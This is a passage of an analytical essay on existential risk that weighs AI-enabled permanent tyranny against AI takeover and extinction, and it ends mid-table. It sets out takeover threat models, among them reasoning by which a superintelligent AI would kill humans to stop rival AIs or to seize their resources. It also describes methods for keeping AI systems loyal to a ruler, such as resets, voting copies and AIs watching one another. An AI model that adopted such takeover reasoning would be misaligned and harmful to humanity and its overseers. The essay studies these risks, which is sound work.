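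The regime could also find resisters before they acted, so unlike Hook's tyrant, it would not have to threaten a whole city to catch a few of them. Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person an AI watcher as capable as a human one. In 2022, renting eight AI chips, which together could probably match the computing speed of a human brain, cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to about $7 trillion a year. The regime might not need to watch everyone so closely, as long as it could stop people from building powerful weapons or a rival force.

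Economic failure doesn't reliably bring down a government. North Korea's survived a famine in the 1990s. AI could make economic failure even less likely to topple a state, because a state whose machines did the research and the work would depend less on willing workers and inventive scientists. Finnveden and his co-authors think a society with AGI could become so rich that it could maintain extreme stability and still give everyone on Earth a very comfortable life. People might then have less reason to rebel.

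AI would not by itself stop foreign countries from forcing an institution to change. Finnveden and his co-authors give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Their strongest claims concern an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, so that the only remaining outside threat would be alien civilisations.

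The extent of domination therefore matters a great deal. If a country won an AI race and ruled half the world, people in the other half could still set an example, shelter exiles and perhaps outcompete it. For this reason, Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and 80,000 Hours warns that global institutions set up to control dangerous technologies could fall into totalitarian hands.

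### How a regime could stop changing

Even a regime that nobody can overthrow may change over time, as officials forget what the founder wanted or reinterpret it to suit themselves. Writing down the founder's aims helps only a little, because later readers can't ask about cases the text doesn't cover, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An AI system that had learned the founder's aims in detail could answer such questions for as long as it ran.

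Computers can also keep a record almost free of errors by storing several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of an item has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the record from earthquakes and fires.

Even if the record is preserved, AI systems might stop obeying it, because they have to learn about a changing world and what they learn could change their aims. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The regime could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and let them vote. Less experienced systems could watch the more experienced ones for signs of disloyalty.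 If an argument kept changing the systems' minds, the regime could ban it or, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

All this requires AI systems that reliably do what the ruler wants, and nobody yet knows how to build them. The three authors think a ruler would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. He would need only human-level systems, and he could use slow and expensive safety methods because he could ban competitors. The same research that keeps AI under human control could therefore help a tyrant keep power. If the research fails, AI takeover is more likely than human tyranny, and people could not recover by waiting for a human ruler to die or human soldiers to desert.

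They are more confident about storing aims and defending a dominant regime than about keeping AI systems loyal, and they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They also worry that a cyberattack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. These are serious doubts, since nobody has run a government this way for even a year. But they are defending the possibility of regimes that last for millions or trillions of years, and in the 10,000-year example a regime that lasts 1,300 years is enough to change the decision.

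### How likely is it to last?

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that someone could build a permanent regime, but they do not estimate how likely anyone is to do so. They allow that almost nobody may want to set up a government they could not change later. The same methods could also protect freedom, for example by preventing coups while leaving voters able to change everything else.

The possibility of permanent domination matters even if we are not sure that domination would be permanent. Suppose that it would last either a century or for ever. In the 10,000-year example, holding firm is the better policy if the chance that domination lasts for ever is above about 12%.

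Caplan's chapter has one of the few explicit estimates of a related risk, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (as quoted by Econlib, 2008). He admits that this involves guesswork. His estimate also combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it then lasts, so it shouldn't be compared with the 12%. If the chance of its arising were 10%, for example, Caplan's 5% would imply a 50% chance that it would last once it existed.

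The chance of escape may also change over time. Under Stalin and Mao, people who waited eventually saw their rulers die and the successors loosen their control. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a regime with AI would not have to be perfectly stable at first. It could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries. Early on, while the regime still needed human engineers and soldiers, people would have their best chance of removing it, and they could lose that chance by waiting for the ruler to die.

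## Would people survive an AI takeover?

People can recover from an AI takeover only if it leaves them alive. The chance that a takeover leads to extinction is the product of two numbers:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given takeover)

Public warnings often give only the chance of a takeover. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and had recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

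Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or shortly afterwards, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived. Yet the subtitle of Wells's article says that AI will probably kill most of us. A 50% chance of takeover would not by itself make that probable, even if every takeover killed most people.

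Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Newsweek). This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely cause of death only has to be more likely than each other cause. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths there.

### The case for extinction

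The best-known case that a takeover would kill everyone is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give such an AI strange aims that it could always pursue further with more energy and matter.

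According to one argument, an AI could kill everyone through indifference alone. People need farmland, water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and the AI could use the same resources for something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that human bodies are also made of useful resources. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought an AI might wipe us out in pursuit of some other goal because it "simply doesn't care about us much either way".

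In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares argues that an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to spare the Earth, even if it had whole galaxies to use. He compares this to how people would treat the wishes of an imagined being that wants only titanium cubes. People would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never use even a spare one for cubes, so that being would see them as monomaniacs.

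Survivors could also be dangerous to the AI, because humans had already built one superintelligence and might build another that could compete with it. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might kill people for this reason before it had any use for their atoms.

The argument that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival is strongest when the AI's hold on power is weak. An AI that controlled every chip factory could prevent a rival without killing anyone, but one that had barely won might not risk leaving people alive. The argument about resources is strongest when the AI is powerful enough to remake the planet, and it requires the AI to care very little about people.

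### The case for survivors

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts much of this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart. But he thinks a very small reason might be enough for the AI to spare them.

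The main cost of sparing people would be delay. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and cost less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people in a shelter while the rest of the biosphere died would be cheaper than preserving the Earth. Keeping them only as digital copies might cost about a trillionth. (How good any of these lives would be is a separate question.)

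Training might give an AI a slight concern for people, or the AI might spare them as part of a bargain. It could one day meet aliens who cared about human survival and would offer something in exchange for it. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. He admits that an AI might not care about such bargains.

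A billionth of the reachable resources could still be a galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Whether an AI's slight concern for people outweighs that depends on the form the concern takes. A reader's comment on Greenblatt's post gives an example in which an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would then give up to eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. That is far more than the solar system but far less than a galaxy, so the AI would kill people if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy. If it instead reserved a fixed share of its resources for people, even a millionth would be more than enough to spare them.

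The same reader puts the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at only 10–15%. Developers who could make an AI care about actual human beings could probably have prevented the takeover. If they only partly succeeded, the AI might prefer simulated people who praised its work all day. Soares's parable ends similarly, with galaxies of vaguely human-shaped puppets and no audience.

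This objection is serious, but I would put the chance higher. Developers might give an AI some ordinary moral concern but fail to make it obedient, and it could then resemble the many people who care a little about others and still take power from them.

Even an AI with some concern for people might kill them. Greenblatt gives three examples: an impatient AI might consider a month's delay a major loss, several AIs racing for resources might be unable to agree to spare anyone, and an AI might never get around to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations.

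Another reason to expect survivors, which Sienicki and Sienicki stress, is that people are so widely scattered that killing everyone would be hard. This is a strong objection to the claim that one engineered pandemic or the collapse of the power grid would cause human extinction. It is much weaker against an AI that has already taken over, which could spend decades looking for survivors or make the whole planet uninhabitable. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore protects people mainly during the takeover, when the AI may also want human allies.

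### Estimates that separate takeover from death

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. He gets this figure by adding up the chances of three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including steps to secure power | 5% |

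The 15% depends mostly on how likely he thinks it is that an AI would care slightly about people. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have some small motivation to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that this motivation would be enough if it existed. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation would save people from industrial expansion. He then makes smaller adjustments for AIs that care more than slightly and AIs that do not want to expand quickly. Replacing the 85% with the reader's 10–15% lowers the 70% to about 10%.

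Greenblatt expects that even in takeovers humanity survives, about 35% of people would die on average. Combined with the 25% chance of extinction, this gives an expected death toll of about half of everyone alive.

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Like Greenblatt, he thought survival depended mainly on whether AI systems cared a little about humans.

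Christiano gave another 9% chance that most people would die without a takeover around the time powerful AI arrived, for example in a more destructive war. He also gave a 15% chance that people would ruin their future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Adding these to the 22% gives a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano's "p(doom)" could therefore be 11%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the term means. He warned that all these numbers were rough and changed from day to day.

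Greenblatt and Christiano rely on much the same argument, that an AI might care slightly about people, and nobody has data on this, so their agreement is not confirmation. Their estimates are reasonable for someone who finds the argument fairly convincing, but someone who doesn't could reasonably put the chance of extinction after takeover above 90%.

The split also helps to compare warnings that sound alike. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He meant within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Christiano's 10% was for takeover within one year. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, a 10% chance of extinction through takeover requires a 40% chance of takeover.

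### Why surveys do not settle it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. Three groups answered slightly different versions, each about the chance that AI causes one or the other.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
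| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Because the question covers both outcomes, a researcher's answer sets an upper limit on their estimate of extinction but no lower limit.

Even so, people often report the results as estimates of extinction. Gizmodo's headline was "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% a mean "extinction risk". The survey paper itself presents the answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" AI Impacts, which ran the survey, refers more carefully in its *FAQ* to "something like human extinction".

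Surveys in 2026, including the Harvard one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, again combined extinction and disempowerment in a single question. In February, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One attendee, who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, could have given the same answer as another, who thought that losing control would make extinction quite likely too.

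Some pollsters ask about loss of control and extinction separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Of these, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the respondents must have thought loss of control at least somewhat likely but not destruction. But YouGov did not ask how likely people thought destruction would be if humans lost control, which is the number we need.

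An online poll at the end of 2025 asked for separate probabilities of mass loss of life and of disempowerment. The median was 15% for each, but at most about a dozen people answered. About 80% of those who answered a question on definitions did not count disempowerment as doom.

Forecasts of deaths avoid the ambiguity about disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast among AI experts was a 12% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3% chance that one would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that was also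 asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity.

These forecasts suggest that many people who expect a disaster do not expect extinction. We can't infer from them how often a takeover would kill everyone, because AI could kill a tenth of humanity without taking over, and a takeover could leave everyone alive.

A better survey would ask for the probability of takeover, then for the probability that everyone dies if it happens. The answers would still be unreliable. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was higher for the question about failure to control AI than for the broader question about AI advances, although a narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues also warn that small changes in wording can have large effects.

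### Splitting one doom figure

Greenblatt thinks most people should act much the same whether takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeover, because takeover would be terrible either way. But the difference can matter a lot to someone who must accept more risk of human tyranny to reduce the risk of takeover.

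Suppose that "doom" means AI takeover and its probability is 20%. A proposed pause would halve this to 10% but add 15 percentage points to the chance of permanent domination by a rival state. Suppose also that living under either AI rule or that state would be k times as bad as extinction.

| Chance that takeover kills everyone | Extinction without the pause | Takeover with survivors without the pause | Pause is better if k is below |
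|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 5% | 15% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 0.64 |

In the first row, the pause removes one point of extinction risk and nine points of takeover with survivors, but adds 15 points of domination by the rival. Domination rises by six points overall, so the threshold is 1/6. In the last row, the pause removes nine points of extinction risk and adds 14 points of domination overall, so the threshold is 9/14.

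Someone who thinks domination is half as bad as extinction should therefore oppose the pause in the first two rows and support it in the last, even though the doom figure is 20% in all three. If AI rule would be much better or worse than rule by the rival state, the thresholds would change again.

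## What would a future run by AI be worth if people survived in it?

An AI takeover that spared people could leave them on a well-kept Earth or in something like a factory farm. Either way, AI systems would also control everything that people might otherwise have reached, including the planets and the stars. The value of such a future therefore has two parts:

value of the future = value of the surviving people's lives + value of everything else

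"Everything else" means whatever AI systems do with the resources people no longer control, including the lives of any conscious AI systems. The Cold War philosophers could ignore this part because Soviet rule would not have created new kinds of minds. With AI, it may be by far the larger part, and it can go badly even if people live well.

### Guardians and reserves

The best case for the survivors is probably a benevolent guardianship, in which AI systems make the important decisions for people's benefit. Some people want this. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. On this view, these systems would do better than people who kept control or locked in today's values.

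AI systems would need less goodwill to tolerate a human reserve. Bales imagines that people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people. Or people might deter them with weapons so destructive, and so well protected, that seizing Earth would not be worth the risk of retaliation.

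Suppose ten billion people are alive when AI takes over, and that they live nine-tenths as well in the reserve as they would have in freedom. On a person-affecting view that counts only these people, k is 0.1, so the reserve is far better than extinction.

The total view also counts the lives that people would have created elsewhere. Suppose free people would eventually have settled other planets and created 999 units of value there for every unit on Earth. The reserve keeps 0.9 of those 1,000 units. If the AI fills the rest of the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing, k is about 0.999, and ten billion comfortable people make almost no difference to the total.

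That figure compares the reserve with an extinction that leaves nothing behind, such as one caused by an asteroid. An AI that killed everyone would still do something with the stars, so we should also compare the reserve with a lethal takeover by the same AI.

| What the AI creates beyond Earth | k, compared with an extinction that leaves nothing | k, compared with a takeover that kills everyone |
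|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Half the value people would have created | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| As much value as people would have created | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, both kinds of takeover reduce the future's value by about half, and sparing people preserves less than a thousandth of that value. In the last row, even the lethal takeover reduces it by only a thousandth, because the AI makes as good use of the stars as people would have.

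These figures assume that people would have spread beyond Earth. If they would have stayed on Earth, there is no future elsewhere to lose, and k is at most 0.1 on the total view too.

### How people could become irrelevant

People could also lose control without a takeover, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people in order to work. They argue that AI could end that need.

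In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People earn wages by making things for others, who pay for those things with their own wages. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that income would stop. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, so even an owner who preferred human managers would feel pressure to replace them.

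A common objection is that people can always find something useful to do at some wage. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that hiring people has costs besides their pay. Employers don't want 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, and adults might one day seem just as unreliable compared with machines. Letting a human surgeon lead an operation would then seem like letting a child do it.

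Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped ordinary people win schools and political rights. They compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies with one funded by oil, whose rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less reason to listen to anyone else.

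Culture has depended on people too. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems created ideas and passed them to each other, an idea could spread no matter how much it harmed people.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Duvenaud expects many would become full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. A government might find such politics too unstable and take away people's influence.

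Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art than ever but have little power in the states around them. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Those the system still feeds and houses might live like cattle on an industrial farm, with no understanding of the system or influence over it.

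The argument shows that people would lose a safeguard, but not that they would end up badly off. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Norway remained democratic after it found oil. But Norway was already a democracy, and its taxpayers, soldiers and officials are still people. No state has ever been able to function without people, so we don't know how such a state would behave.

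Duvenaud thinks the biggest reason for hope is that people would have AI advisers to warn them and help them respond. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let everyone use AI that could organise a really effective protest against them.

### Cruelty and neglect

An AI system might force people to work for it, or treat them as a threat. Bales thinks this is most plausible if the system's aims have no limit in time or scale. For example, a trading system that only has to advise on one share in the next minute would gain little by controlling anyone. A system whose aim is to make as much money as possible, forever, might extract all the work it could from people and punish even minor interference.

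But such a system would need abilities within a fairly narrow range. It would have to be strong enough to overpower people, yet still need their labour or be vulnerable to their resistance. A much stronger system could do the work better itself. Bales doubts that we can assume this "Goldilocks zone" exists, and points out that an AI might pass through it and then leave people alone. Even within that range, trade might take fewer resources than force, as it often does between countries.

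An AI could neglect people no matter how far its abilities exceeded theirs. If it took their land and water out of indifference, it might not kill everyone, and some people could survive in poverty for a long time.

It would probably take something more specific than an AI's indifference to make most lives worse than no life at all. An AI that valued only human survival, for example, might keep people alive long after they wanted to die. A mistake like that could raise k above 1 on both the total and the person-affecting views.

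On the total view, k can be above 1 even if every human is comfortable. Suppose the AI leaves people in the same pleasant reserve, worth 0.9 units, but runs its industries with conscious workers whose suffering is worth −500 units. The future is then worth about −499 units instead of 1,000, and k is about 1.5.

### How sure is Carlsmith that disempowerment would be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith is 95% confident that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly everyone without people intending it, though he says he has not thought about this premise very much. He argues mainly that the reasons to expect uncontrolled AI systems to build a good future are weak.

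One such reason would be that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the right aims. Carlsmith doubts this. If we program an AI to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it won't conclude that winning, or reducing poverty, is objectively better and start trying to do that instead. It could learn exactly what people mean by "good" and still try to lose.

Another possible reason is that intelligent agents learn to cooperate. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess. But intelligent, strategic people have committed many atrocities, and he thinks it would be unwise to rely on such cooperation when AI systems are far more powerful than people.

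He concedes that AI systems might be conscious, enjoy their lives, satisfy their own preferences or share some human values without anyone planning it. He does not examine these possibilities, so 95% seems too confident.

Lowering the probability of the last premise would not change his overall estimate much. His other five premises imply about a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, so the chance of existential catastrophe is about 5.1% if the last premise is 95% likely and 2.7% if it is 50% likely. (In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) But this premise is the most important of the six for judging how bad survival under AI would be compared with extinction.

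### Would AI successors have good lives?

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett examines the possibilities Carlsmith set aside. Octopuses and people are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too.

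A conscious AI could enjoy pursuing an aim that seems pointless to us. Barnett does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and satisfying either desire could improve the life of whoever has it. He also expects AI systems that learn from human writing to acquire values somewhat like ours.

Barnett then asks how good a future would be in which people control AI. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. People usually create conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. He expects people who control AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He concludes that, on the total view, making AI share human preferences might be roughly neutral, although it would clearly benefit people alive today.

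A future under human control could also go badly for AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral concern, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. We therefore can't assume that a future with people in charge would otherwise be good.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett that non-human minds matter. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that they want humanity to build superintelligence one day and would welcome strange new civilisations. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want a universe full of flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds do not value variety, so the first to gain power would probably use everything for its own purposes.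 They conclude that people who want a diverse future cannot hand control to just any mind, much as a tolerant society cannot give power to people who would end tolerance.

Paul Christiano takes a position between these two. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says it would be "just as accurate to compare AI to the corporations we create" as to think of AI systems as humanity's children, as some people do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit.

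In the same 2018 essay, Christiano separates the question of whether an AI's welfare matters from the question of whether we should be happy with what it chooses to do. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the universe with things that have no value. This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because the AI systems in charge might find unconscious machines more efficient for nearly everything, and their own happiness might then account for very little of what they build.

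Christiano tentatively guessed that AI successors would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align AI, though he thought further work could lower the estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. If we count an extinction that leaves nothing as a total loss, his guess implies a k of about 0.75 on the total view. He would call an AI a good successor only if he preferred handing it the world to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must create a future worth at least 0.9.

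Barnett's comparison with people also leaves out what a minority could do. Suppose people use only 1% of their resources to create good lives on purpose, and each unit used this way produces a thousand times as much happiness as a unit used for anything else. That 1% then produces about ten times as much happiness as the other 99%. AI systems could do the same, but only if some of them wanted to and had resources of their own. But a small minority of people could also create enormous suffering, so this is a reason to favour human control only if generosity is more common than cruelty.

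Some people would object to humans being replaced even by better minds. *Why I am not a successionist* compares this to a world where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. A chimpanzee could object without denying that the llamas are good. Barnett would call a similar preference for the human species speciesist. This disagreement is about whether people may care more about their own kind, so learning more about which machines are conscious would not settle it.

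Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to support one "legacy human" might instead run millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally superior, so keeping the human alive would come to look irresponsible. On the total view, that judgment would be correct if the virtual beings really were conscious and happy. An AI that cared impartially about everyone's happiness might therefore have a reason to close a reserve where humans lived.

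### What is self-government worth?

Even if AI systems treated people well and used the stars well, people would no longer govern themselves. Bales's distinction between power to do things and power over others helps identify what they would lose. Power to do things includes the ability to build a good life, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while the patients gain years of life. Power over others is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A guardian AI could give everyone much more power to do things while keeping power over all of them.

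Power over people is not always objectionable. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players agree to this, and the coach does it for their benefit. A guardian AI might care about people as much as the coach cares about the team, but people could not leave its rule the way players can leave a team. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, thinks power over others can amount to domination even if nobody uses it, as when a slave has a kind master.

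The kind master troubles us partly because he might change his mind. An AI guardian could also change or make a terrible mistake, and nobody could remove it. This is a good reason to fear guardianship, but it concerns people's future welfare. To find out whether self-government matters for its own sake, we have to imagine a guardian that is certain to remain kind and competent.

Many people give up political influence for a better life. Millions of Indians have moved from a democracy to the United Arab Emirates, where they cannot choose the government, usually for better pay. But they can go back to India, so their choice shows only that they accept living without a vote for a time.

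We can at least work out how much self-government would have to matter for life under the guardian to be worse than a free life. Suppose self-government accounts for a share g of the value of a free life, and the guardian would make the rest of life 20% better than people could make it themselves. A life under the guardian is then worth 1.2 × (1 − g) times as much as a free one. If g is less than a sixth, people are better off under the guardian and k is negative. If g is 0.3, k is 0.16. Guardianship is as bad as extinction for the people living under it only if g is 1, which would mean that nothing else in life has any value.

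Jaspers thought that life under total rule was no longer truly human, but his description does not fit a mild guardianship. People could still argue about religion, write novels and climb dangerous mountains. They could still make sacrifices, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, unless the AI had made donation unnecessary. The guardian might take over most of the scientific work that Knutzen wants humanity to finish, which would be a real loss to anyone who thinks people should do it themselves. But much of what makes life worth living would remain.

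Jaspers's claim is more convincing if the guardian keeps people content by controlling what they believe and want, which Bales mentions as another way for AI systems to gain influence. People might say they were happy and had chosen everything freely, and someone who values only happiness would see nothing wrong. But these people would no longer be running their own lives, let alone their society. This is much closer to the total rule Jaspers feared, even without camps or police.

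Carlsmith's objection to disempowerment that nobody intended would not apply if people chose a guardian themselves. But their consent would not cover their great-grandchildren, who would live under the same guardian. Christiano gives another reason for caution, which applies even if self-government has no value in itself. People who keep control can hand it over later, but they can't take it back from an AI they cannot remove. However, Barnett points out that delaying advanced AI would also delay its benefits for people alive today, some of whom might die of diseases it could have cured.

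## How do the catastrophes short of extinction rank?

A policy can make one survivable catastrophe less likely and another more likely. If engineers found a better way to make AI systems do what their owners want, AI takeover would become less likely, but the owners could use the systems to rule everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI with human goals probably involve this trade-off. They consider both outcomes catastrophic but do not rank them, so we cannot use their argument to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

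### What the classifications leave open

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into a far more advanced "posthuman" civilisation. In a shriek, such a civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses almost everything we value.

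Bostrom ranks the bangs roughly by how likely they are to cause extinction, but he does not rank the other classes by how bad they are. His shrieks include a takeover by a badly programmed AI, a repressive world government, and a world that reflects the wishes of one selfish person who has uploaded his mind to a computer. He says these wishes could be "worse than worthless". A shriek can therefore be anything from a disappointing future to one worse than extinction.

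He revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The new classes depend on technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest possible control over nature:

- Human extinction happens before maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the value it could have had.
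- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Bostrom calls the other three classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because each could destroy most of the future's value, but the differences between them can still be huge. His most cautious estimate is that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, the difference between a catastrophe that preserved a tenth of the future's value and one that preserved none would be equivalent to a million billion lives.

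By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originates on Earth, including machines. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a rich civilisation in which nothing was conscious, he would call that flawed realisation, but in this report it counts as extinction. His scale of severity also has a single level, "crushing", for both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life, so it can't be used to judge whether being killed is worse than living under a permanent tyranny.

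As a rule of thumb, Bostrom suggests maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, as under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, it makes no difference whether a policy would fail by killing everyone or by leaving people in a comfortable reserve. A worldwide Nazi-style regime that fell after ten years would count as OK, although Bostrom says it would be extremely horrible. He adds that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one, so the rule cannot replace a ranking of catastrophes.

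*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into three classes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. These divisions help explain why a dystopia lasts, but not how bad it is. For example, people could be miserable in a dystopia that their religion taught them to want, or fairly comfortable in one that nobody wanted.

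### Five outcomes

Each class covers a wide range of outcomes, so we need to compare specific ones. The figures below are invented, except for the death toll of the AI takeover, which is Greenblatt's estimate for takeovers that humanity survives.

| Outcome | Severity | Permanence | Numbers affected | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with recovery | 50% of people die; the rest live half as well | 300 years | Everyone alive and about a dozen later generations | Almost everything |
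| Permanent collapse | 90% die; the rest live half as well | Until humanity dies out, tens of thousands of years later | Everyone alive, then a small population in each generation | Farming, family life, art and local self-government, but no industry |
| Lasting human tyranny | 5% die; the rest live 0.7 times as well | For ever | Everyone, including later people on other planets | Whatever the rulers allow, including advanced technology |
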